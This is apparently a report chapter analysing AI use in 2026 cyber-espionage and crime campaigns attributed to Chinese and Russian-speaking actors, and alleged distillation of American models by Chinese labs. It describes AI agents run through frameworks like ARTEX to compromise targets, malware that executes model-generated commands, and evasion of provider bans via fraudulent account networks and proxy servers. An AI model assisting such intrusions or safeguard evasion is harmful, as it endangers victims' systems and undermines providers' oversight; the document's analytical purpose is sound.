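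Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) says that Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that targets governments and defence organisations, also uses generative AI to develop exploits.

Claude Code also works with other companies' models, so it is easy to misidentify the model an attacker used. In a campaign that analysts reconstructed from the attackers' logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the techniques and wrote the scripts, while Claude Code ran the commands. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes this as a division of labour between two AI models, but it also quotes the analysts as calling DeepSeek "the underlying reasoning model", which suggests that Anthropic may have supplied only the tool and not a model.

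The attackers in that campaign exploited government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. They had got only as far as reconnaissance and preparing phishing messages against the American government. Deepwatch, a security company, describes the campaign as "attributed with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators", so it is unclear how sure anyone is that the state was involved.

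Other cases from the summer are even weaker evidence of state activity. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced one campaign to a Chinese-speaking individual who directed DeepSeek through a messaging app, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the AI agent attacked 460 targets, largely by itself, and obtained login cookies from three systems. That 0.7% success rate would be poor for a human team spending a day on each target, but it matters much less when each attempt takes only a little computing time.

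An attack on Taiwan's government in early July did far more damage. The Israeli firm Dream found that up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts. They stole more than 2,500 personnel records, then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was behind it, and Lee notes that Dream could not identify the model. The attack may have been a Chinese state operation run on a Chinese model, but the published evidence does not establish either point.

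### The South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial companies. Within days, seven had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Almost all of them were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported about 40,000, and Shinhan Bank, which reported about 25,000. KB Kookmin Bank reported only 119. The stolen data included names, contact details, incomes and loan limits. The attacker got in through systems such as a loan-inquiry service for brokers and a mobile work system for employees, without breaching the banks' core networks.

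Investigators found traces of ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing tool that a Chinese security engineer published in 2026. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX gives an AI model tools, records what the model discovers, and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. It can also run on American models (The Korea Times, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026).

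CrowdStrike identified the models from session histories and configuration files that the attacker had left exposed to the internet on two servers. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in Claude Code sessions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). Several news reports say the attacker asked "Claude" where to sell the stolen data, but some of the Claude Code sessions ran on GLM-5.3 or Grok, so the model that answered may not have been Anthropic's.

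This is the clearest case so far of an attacker using GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that roughly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. But the attacker used the model for supporting tasks, and no published account describes it producing a new exploit.

CrowdStrike did not attribute the attacks to any state or known group, but concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the company based this on the use of ARTEX and on prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are better evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX. The attacker's questions about where to sell Korean data suggest crime rather than espionage, though a spy could ask them as cover.

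In one session the attacker asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied personal details that pointed to a person in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker but cannot confirm it. The attacker also gave inconsistent ages, first entering a birth date that would make the person 19 and then an age of 26. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that a man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

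The South Korean security firm Logpresso found another possible lead in the session's Telegram username, which had belonged to a moderator of an online community set up by Vitas, a Chinese group that takes websites offline for paying clients. Logpresso said this did not prove who had carried out the attacks or that only one person was involved, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*. On 8 October, the South Korean police were still considering both an individual and an organised group. They had identified 28 internet addresses, most of which the attacker had used to hide the real traces, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

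Members of Congress have nevertheless used the case in their argument about China. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the two chairmen call South Korea "an early warning" about Chinese models. That warning is reasonable, since the intruders used the models for much of the work, but it would be wrong to count the breaches as an attack by the Chinese state.

### Vapor Panda and the 14 countries

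Three weeks later, CrowdStrike reported a campaign with a much stronger link to espionage. A group it calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. ARTEX again ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

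CrowdStrike linked the ARTEX controller to the infrastructure of Vapor Panda, which it says has targeted governments, think tanks and energy companies since 2021. It calls the group "China-nexus", a term for hackers with ties to China that doesn't specify who gives the orders. Adam Meyers, who heads the company's work on adversaries, went further and called it a nation-state actor. Although CrowdStrike named no ministry or military unit, a link to the group's infrastructure is much better evidence than the language of a prompt.

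The number of victims depends on what counts as a compromise. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside only nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor (a hidden way back into the system). But the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had succeeded. The success rate could therefore range from under 5% to about 70%.

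The agents mainly added speed and breadth. Meyers said that a person typing by hand typically manages up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. According to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), the agents also tried several routes at once and switched when one failed, which CrowdStrike thinks lets a single operator attack more targets with a wider range of techniques. A high command rate includes dead ends, so one operator would not necessarily do the work of nearly forty.

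In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times AISI's limit for an attempt on The Last Ones. Reading that many tokens would cost about $1,200 at the price AISI paid to run Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek is cheap to run. Real attackers can evidently afford much longer attempts than the government tests allow.

A human operator still stepped in at important points, with instructions in Chinese. At a Greek government organisation, the operator gave the agents a directory file from 2022 containing old keys that probably still worked, plus another key that the operator said came from a 2024 email leak. The agents used them to read mailboxes and reach the internal network. The agents made the intrusion faster, but it depended on stolen keys that nobody had replaced. Help Net Security notes that the campaign's techniques were familiar.

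Microsoft found another China-aligned group, Storm-0940, using ARTEX, and blames the group for compromising the ConnectWise Cloud Backup service. In several cases, the group gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting the victim, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

Google's threat researchers have seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use ARTEX since late August. Rohit Nambiar, one of the researchers, called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers, which is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's description of an established espionage group. He also said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because it was being misused, but copies still circulate, so finding the tool in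 an attack will be less and less useful for identifying the attacker.

The security company Kaspersky described a smaller campaign in which people and an AI agent divided the work. Chinese-speaking attackers broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by hand, spent about a day looking around and then went quiet for two weeks. They then installed an AI-directed agent, which secured its access and explored the machine within two minutes. Three to four days later, the attackers controlled the network's administrator accounts. Kaspersky did not connect the attackers to any known group.

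### What investigators cannot see

Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because the hackers' requests passed through its service. Over ten days it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have had logs to read or accounts to close. Safeguards on open-weight models can also be removed cheaply. The House chairmen estimated that removing them from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

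However, using an open-weight model doesn't always mean running it privately. The attacker in South Korea probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller or an intermediary service, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026). If so, the requests went through someone else's servers, and whoever ran them could in principle have noticed the attack. But an intermediary can hide the customer's identity from the company that runs the model. Lee also argues that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their products, so even misuse they could see may never become public. In such cases, the information is missing because of how companies behave, and more could become public if they published threat reports as American companies do.

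A fall in reported cases could therefore hide a rise in attacks. Suppose hackers carry out 100 AI-assisted attacks in a year, 80 of them on closed models. If investigators recognise the use of AI in half of the attacks on closed models but only a tenth of the others, they will report

80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 42 cases

Suppose the number of attacks doubles the next year, but only 40 of the 200 use closed models. Investigators will then report

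40 × 0.5 + 160 × 0.1 = 36 cases

In this example, the number of reports falls by 14% although attacks have doubled. The detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Actual reports have been rising so far. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and had already counted 126 in October when it reported on Vapor Panda. Some of that increase may come from investigators learning what to look for.

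When attackers run an open-weight model themselves, investigators can't get its logs from the developer, but victims can still find a backdoor, and unusually fast commands may be a sign that an AI agent sent them. Investigators have also relied heavily on attackers' mistakes, such as the open directories in the South Korean case and the public shared drive where CyCraft found the start-up's screenshots, so the known cases are probably weighted towards careless operators. A disciplined intelligence service running a model privately would leave much less evidence. Vapor Panda's operator at one point told the agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's security software.

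Attackers still need servers and internet domains to reach their victims, and governments can seize those. On 26 August, the US Justice Department seized the domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network built by a Chinese contractor group, according to Lee. The group worked for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the military, and had operated since May 2018, long before AI agents could do such work.

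## Russian military hackers, borrowed models and Russia's own AI

In July 2025, hackers posing as ministry officials emailed Ukrainian government offices from hijacked accounts. The emails carried a program that CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, named LAMEHUG and linked to APT28, the group that Western governments attribute to the GRU. Once on a victim's computer, LAMEHUG used an AI model to generate the commands it needed to steal documents. The model was Alibaba's Qwen, running on the American platform Hugging Face, so Russia's best-documented AI attack used no Russian AI.

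### What LAMEHUG did

Google calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), it posed as an image generator. While the victim typed image descriptions, it sent prewritten requests in plain English to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for writing code. One request was for commands to collect information about the computer and its network, and another for commands to copy office documents from the user's folders. The malware ran whatever came back without checking it and sent the results to the attackers. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, by Ukraine's information protection agency, SSSCIP, adds that the attackers controlled the malware through legitimate servers they had hacked.

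The model added very little skill, since any competent programmer could have written these commands in a few minutes and put them in the malware. The likely advantage is concealment, because antivirus software that looks for known malicious commands finds none in the file, and the model may word them differently each time. But relying on the model also means the malware fails if the victim's network blocks Hugging Face or if the model makes a mistake. The requests to the model are fixed text, so scanners can be updated to detect them.

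CERT-UA attributed the campaign to APT28 with only medium confidence, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Google named APT28 without qualification. It says it saw the group using the malware in June, before the Ukrainian reports of 10 July. It therefore probably had its own evidence, though it didn't publish its reasoning. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking tools, also names APT28. The catalogue relies on others' reports, so it shouldn't count as a third independent attribution.

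Analysts disagree about LAMEHUG's importance mainly because some are judging how new it was and others what it achieved. MITRE ATT&CK calls it the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack. Google says only that this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation, and describes such malware as "still nascent". *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, a summary by the security company OffSeq, treats it as an apparent proof of concept. Google also found newer samples that were better disguised and contacted the attackers differently, which suggests that APT28 thought the tool worth improving. But Google does not claim that LAMEHUG stole anything that ordinary malware would have missed.

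In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar imaging and to get help with simple scripts. OpenAI closed the accounts. Seventeen months later, the group was apparently using a Chinese model inside its malware, probably through stolen access tokens. There is no evidence that losing the OpenAI accounts caused the switch, but the change shows how easily a group can switch suppliers.

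### State hackers, criminals and groups in between

Investigators have since found AI in several other operations with Russian links. Most of these links are weaker than the one to APT28.

| Case | Attacker, according to investigators | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | APT28, with medium confidence | Produced commands during the attack |
| Wrecksteel, 2025 | UAC-0219, an espionage group | Probably wrote scripts |
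| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, 2026 | Suspected Russia-linked hackers | Wrote filler code to hide the malware |
| GREYVIBE, since August 2025 | Russian speakers with criminal ties who serve Russian state interests | Helped with lures, malware and commands |
| UNC5792, 2026 | A Russia-based group | Helped monitor Telegram channels |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Russian speakers, no group or state named | Built exploits and used them |

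CERT-UA had already noticed AI-written code in the first half of 2025. Its researchers believed that the group UAC-0219 had used AI to write scripts for the Wrecksteel malware, The Record reported. Using AI this way saves a programmer time but doesn't give the group a new ability.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the next two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, as part of Russia-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Language models had added harmless-looking code to both as camouflage, though it did nothing useful. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, the model had also left comments explaining which blocks of code were unused, which could help investigators identify the padding.

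*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another case from 2026, in which UNC5792 tried out AI models in bots that searched Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. Google has also found suspected AI voice cloning in Operation Overload, a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that impersonated journalists. Neither case is evidence about Russia's ability to break into computers, since the first had more to do with surveillance and the second with propaganda.

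#### GREYVIBE

*GREYVIBE*, by Hassan Nejad of the Finnish security company WithSecure, is the fullest account of a Russian-speaking group using AI. It covers attacks on Ukrainian soldiers, officials, businesses and civilians since at least August 2025. In one campaign, the attackers used fake female profiles on Telegram to send people to websites for invented adult clubs, where the targets downloaded spyware. The confirmed victims included Ukrainian combatants, many of them in Kharkiv.

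GREYVIBE used OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram to help make pictures and websites, write malware and prepare commands for computers it had already broken into. Hassan Nejad thinks AI was part of the group's normal work and not an experiment. AI may have made up for skills the group lacked and let it replace its tools more often, which makes it harder for investigators to link its attacks.

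WithSecure rates GREYVIBE's sophistication as low to moderate, even with its use of AI. LegionRelay, a remote-control program that the group probably wrote with AI, had design flaws that exposed part of the system behind it. WithSecure used these flaws to watch the attackers for an extended period. A more experienced team might have caught the flaws, whether a person or the AI introduced them.

GREYVIBE's relationship with the Russian state is unclear. The targets fit Russian intelligence needs, and the operators kept Moscow working hours. But they also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines, which an intelligence officer has little reason to do, and a version of their malware turned up in unrelated criminal campaigns. WithSecure has high confidence that the work serves Russian interests and moderate confidence that the group has criminal ties. It says the members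 could be criminals whom a state service recruited or a separate group that takes orders from one, so it would be wrong to count GREYVIBE simply as a state group.

#### The first fully automated attack

The most advanced case involving Russian-speaking hackers has the weakest connection to the Russian state. On 16 November 2026, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it believes is the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that, as late as September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

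Google calls the system exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that several AI agents continuously compared versions of widely used software from before and after a patch. They worked out the flaw from the changes, wrote an exploit and ran it against targets automatically. Attackers have long studied patches this way, but the work used to require skilled people.

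Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google named no group or government. It based its description of the hackers mainly on Russian comments in the code, which don't show who employed the programmer. The hackers also had a script that deleted rival attackers' hidden access points. Criminals competing for the same websites have an obvious motive to do this, but a spy might also want to keep others out.

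Exploit_agent ran on a mix of frontier models and models that the hackers hosted themselves. Otto doesn't identify the models, so it is unclear whether the exploits came from American models, Chinese models, or something the hackers had trained. The hackers had no known laboratory behind them, but they could connect existing models into a working system.

The method may suit criminals better than spies. Google found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces. A criminal who wants to break into many poorly maintained websites can accept that, but the GRU may want to stay in a ministry's network for months.

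#### How Russia compares with China and North Korea

In a May 2026 review of state-linked hackers' use of AI, Google singled out groups from China and North Korea for using it to find software flaws. One North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. The Russia-linked examples in the same review involved hiding malware and spreading propaganda. On this evidence, Russian state groups have used AI less ambitiously than Chinese ones.

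But Google has the clearest view of how its own Gemini models are used, and Russian services may be avoiding them. In January 2025, its analysts reported that Russian state hackers were making little use of Gemini. They suggested that the hackers might prefer Russian tools or models on their own machines, where Western companies could not monitor them. The known Russian cases therefore probably overrepresent groups like GREYVIBE, which used American services and made mistakes.

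No public evidence shows a Russian service trying to build, buy or steal a model of Mythos's class. That is only weak evidence that none has tried, because Russia keeps most military and intelligence purchases secret. There is no good Russian equivalent of the tenders that showed what Chinese units wanted.

### Russia's own models

Russia's two main developers of language models are Sber, a state-controlled bank that makes GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex. Russian engineers can handle a very large model. In November 2025, Sber published the weights of a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, nearly as many as Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

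Size is a poor guide to ability, however. Z.ai's models improved sharply from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without getting larger. The British and American government tests of the leading Chinese models included no Russian model, and neither did Irregular's private tests of them. Russian developers often quote their results on MERA, a set of Russian-language tasks, but Sber researchers helped create it, and it doesn't test exploit building. No independent cyber score puts GigaChat or a Yandex model near the frontier.

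In February 2025, Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, said it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Russia's military hackers have relied on Alibaba too. Starting from existing weights is sensible engineering and saves a great deal of computing power, but it means that a model with a Russian name isn't necessarily evidence that Russia could have produced it alone.

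#### Chips and computing power

Russia started with modest computing power. In November 2021, Yandex's largest supercomputer ranked 19th on the Top500 list of the world's fastest publicly reported systems. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stopped selling there.

Russia has obtained AI servers despite the restrictions. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers designed for AI to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. Servers of this type hold eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, so the shipments could have contained nearly 8,900 GPUs. It isn't publicly known who ended up with the servers, whether they are running, or how many others have reached Russia, so any total for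 Russian computing power is a rough guess. Supercomputer rankings don't help much because they omit systems whose owners don't report them.

DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 GPUs in about two months. If one Russian developer had obtained even a quarter of the Indian shipments, it would have had enough chips for a similar run. But DeepSeek's figure covers only the final run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. V3 was also poor at hacking and is now well behind the frontier. The smuggled servers could help Russia train a respectable model, but they don't make it a competitor of Anthropic or Z.ai.

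#### Cooperation with China

Russia has looked to China for help. In January 2025, the Kremlin published Vladimir Putin's order for the government and Sber to develop cooperation with China on AI. A month later, a senior Sber executive told Reuters that the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists.

These announcements show what Russia wanted, but they don't mention hacking or show that China has supplied chips or unpublished models. A Chinese lab would also have reason to hesitate before helping a Russian state bank, since it could face further American sanctions. Russia can get the most relevant models without an agreement. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which roughly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, anyone could download it, including Russian hackers.

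### The hardware a downloader needs

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The computer has to keep the model's parameters in the fast memory of its GPUs, and the amount depends on how precisely it stores each number. Counts of GLM-5.3's parameters range from about 744 to 753 billion. At the lower count and one byte per parameter, the weights take

744 billion × 1 byte = 744 GB

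A server with eight GPUs of 141 GB each has

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The model therefore fits on one server with 384 GB to spare, or 375 GB with the higher parameter count. It needs spare memory to keep track of the text it is working on, and a long attack produces a lot of text.

Older servers have less memory. Many GPUs from the time of the Indian shipments have 80 GB each, which makes 640 GB for eight.

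| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | Eight 80 GB GPUs (640 GB) | Eight 141 GB GPUs (1,128 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 1,488 GB | Too large | Too large |
| 1 byte | 744 GB | Too large | Fits |
| Half a byte | 372 GB | Fits | Fits |

An organisation with only the older servers could connect two of them or compress the model to half a byte per parameter. Compression loses some precision, so the model may make more mistakes. That could be a handicap in building exploits, where one wrong memory address can ruin the attempt.

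LAMEHUG's model was much smaller. Its 32 billion parameters take 64 GB at two bytes each, so it would have fitted on a single 80 GB GPU, and a lack of hardware probably isn't why APT28 used Hugging Face. More plausibly, APT28 used it because a request to a well-known American website attracts less attention than one to an unfamiliar server. Alibaba had released the model in November 2024, about seven months before Google saw the malware, so APT28 wasn't trying to use the best available model either.

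#### From one server to a campaign

A single server can run the model, but it can't support a large campaign. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Suppose that a server can read 10,000 tokens a second, which is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. One such intrusion would then occupy it for

1,400,000,000 / 10,000 = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours

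The server could handle six or seven intrusions of this size in the 11 days CrowdStrike described. If each of the roughly 140 targets that CrowdStrike counted as compromised had required as many tokens, the attackers would have needed about 21 servers. The true number could be much lower, because most intrusions were probably smaller and a server can often reuse its computations for text it has already processed.

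The Indian shipments cost about $270,000 per server, so 21 servers would cost less than $6 million. A military intelligence service could afford them even if newer machines cost twice as much. By contrast, DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used about 2.8 million GPU hours, which would take one eight-GPU server about 40 years. Export controls can therefore hinder a Russian laboratory training its own model much more than they can hinder the GRU in using a downloaded one.

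Some hackers also steal computing power along with access to good models. Google considers the cost of both one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security. In a case that Mitchell describes, an intruder took over part of a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services there and asked for more GPU capacity. Google did not link the case to Russia. APT28 probably did something similar on a smaller scale by using stolen Hugging Face tokens.

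### What Russia must still supply

A downloaded model does not come with targets or access to their networks. For LAMEHUG, the attackers needed a convincing pretext, hijacked email accounts and hacked servers before they could use Qwen. They also had to write the malware that sent requests to the model and ran the commands it returned. Russian intelligence services have done this kind of work for years, but a newcomer with the same model would struggle with it.

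Experienced operators can also make up for GLM-5.3's weakness at long attacks, so a service like the GRU could gain more from the model than its test scores suggest. A group like GREYVIBE might not notice the model's mistakes. Russia would need engineers to connect the model to hacking tools, but free frameworks now do much of that work, and exploit_agent shows that some Russian speakers can build their own.

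Russia could also improve a borrowed model through post-training, as Z.ai did with its own GLM-5.2. Yandex and Sber employ people who know how to do this. If the state gave them enough computing power and a stock of hacking tasks that a program can check, they might produce a specialised model stronger than the one they downloaded. Nobody has published evidence that they have tried. Repeating Z.ai's success would take more than hardware, because Z.ai hasn't fully disclosed its methods or training tasks.

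The evidence so far suggests that Russia uses other countries' models for hacking and does only a little model-building of its own. Its services can keep roughly up to date with the best open-weight model, apart from the time they take to put it to use. They depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish new models. If those companies stopped, Russia would keep every model it had already downloaded, but it would have to improve them itself or find another way to get newer ones.

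## Getting at American models: distillation and refused access

Russian hackers can download Chinese models, and American officials say Chinese companies built those models largely by distilling American ones, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Tighter controls on access to American models could slow Chinese companies if distillation explains most of China's progress, but would mostly inconvenience American companies' own customers if it explains little.

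### How distillation works

Distillation is a normal part of building AI. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. American companies object when a competitor does it without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory has to get around that ban to collect Claude's answers.

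Chinese labs usually get at American models through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that spread requests over networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to Lawfare, the people who set up such accounts forge identity documents or, if that fails, travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass identity checks in person. The requests then go through "transfer stations", proxy servers that hide where they came from.

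Once it has access, the laboratory sends many similar prompts. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

The laboratory then filters the answers. With programming tasks it can run the code and keep only what works. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers of the American model, the teacher. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training tries to reduce

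L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives that token a 10% chance, it adds 2.3 to the total. At 90%, it adds only 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

A lab can also use the teacher in the student's reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to supply rewards. Other prompts were for generating new practice tasks. A model trained this way learns partly from Claude even if it never copies Claude's solutions.

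#### What the student misses

Distillation copies answers, coding habits and ways of using tools well, because they are all visible in the output. Reasoning is harder to copy. Before answering, a modern model typically writes out a long chain of reasoning in which it tries ideas, corrects mistakes and starts again. American companies hide much of this text, partly to prevent distillation, so the student model has to be trained on the teacher's answers without the hidden reasoning that led to them.

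Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation reviewed more than 60 papers by Chinese scientists with military links who were trying to transfer the reasoning of Western models into smaller ones they could run themselves. He said it was much harder to teach a model the reasoning behind an answer than the answer itself, according to Business Today's *Chinese defence AI reportedly trained using OpenAI, Anthropic outputs*.

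DeepSeek allegedly tried to get around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine the reasoning behind it, step by step. An explanation written afterwards is probably tidier than the original reasoning. A student model trained on such explanations may learn to explain a solution but not to recover from mistakes, and recovering from mistakes is much of the work of building an exploit.

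### The allegations and their numbers

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations, in February, June and September 2026:

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000, shared with the next two |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February | Over 3.4 million | See above |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February | Over 13 million | See above |
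| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day stretch |

The first Alibaba figure comes from a letter Anthropic sent to two senators on 10 June, which Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes at length. The second comes from Anthropic's September report, as described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures together would be wrong.

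Alibaba's alleged methods also seem to have become less careful. In the spring, each of its accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer might reach. At the summer peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the average could have been as high as 850 per account.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a laboratory gained. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the February total, but it reported in January 2025 that about 800,000 good examples were enough to give smaller models much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model. But even 151 million exchanges are too few to train a base model. If each had 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion, or 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale could matter a great deal in post-training, but the laboratory still needs a capable model to start from.

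Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded live customer conversations to Claude, passed off its answers as their own, and kept them for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. One came from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If that is right, Moonshot was exposing Chinese security officials' questions to an American company.

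The September report also accuses Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. SenseTime allegedly bought Claude transcripts from data vendors. If so, closing its accounts would not have stopped it from getting them.

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, as Just Security notes. These accounts support Anthropic's, though the three companies have the same commercial interest and now share information on the matter.

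#### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' model development, "not merely a supplement", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

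SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the agencies' claims by company. Moonshot allegedly used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost $5.6 million, because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

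The agencies alleged that the campaign fed the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and listed Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among its targets. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before either of those American models existed, so their outputs can only have helped later DeepSeek models or updates. The older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

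The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this was an inference, offered without direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated anything. A government may well know what its leading AI companies are doing without having ordered it.

#### The House committees' third finding

The two House committees that published the military tenders concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and that American firms help by supplying training data. Yeni Şafak identifies these firms as data-labelling companies, which pay people to write and grade training examples. Buying such data is ordinary commerce and doesn't require fake accounts.

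The finding doesn't independently confirm the earlier claims. The House Homeland Security Committee lists the September advisory among the investigation's sources, and the committees also consulted American AI developers, who include the accusers.

#### Denials and public evidence

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. In April, its embassy in Washington called the White House's version "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the claims as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

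The laboratories have said much less. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Standard reported that Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about the June letter. Their silence doesn't show that the allegations are true, especially when a company risks American sanctions whatever it says.

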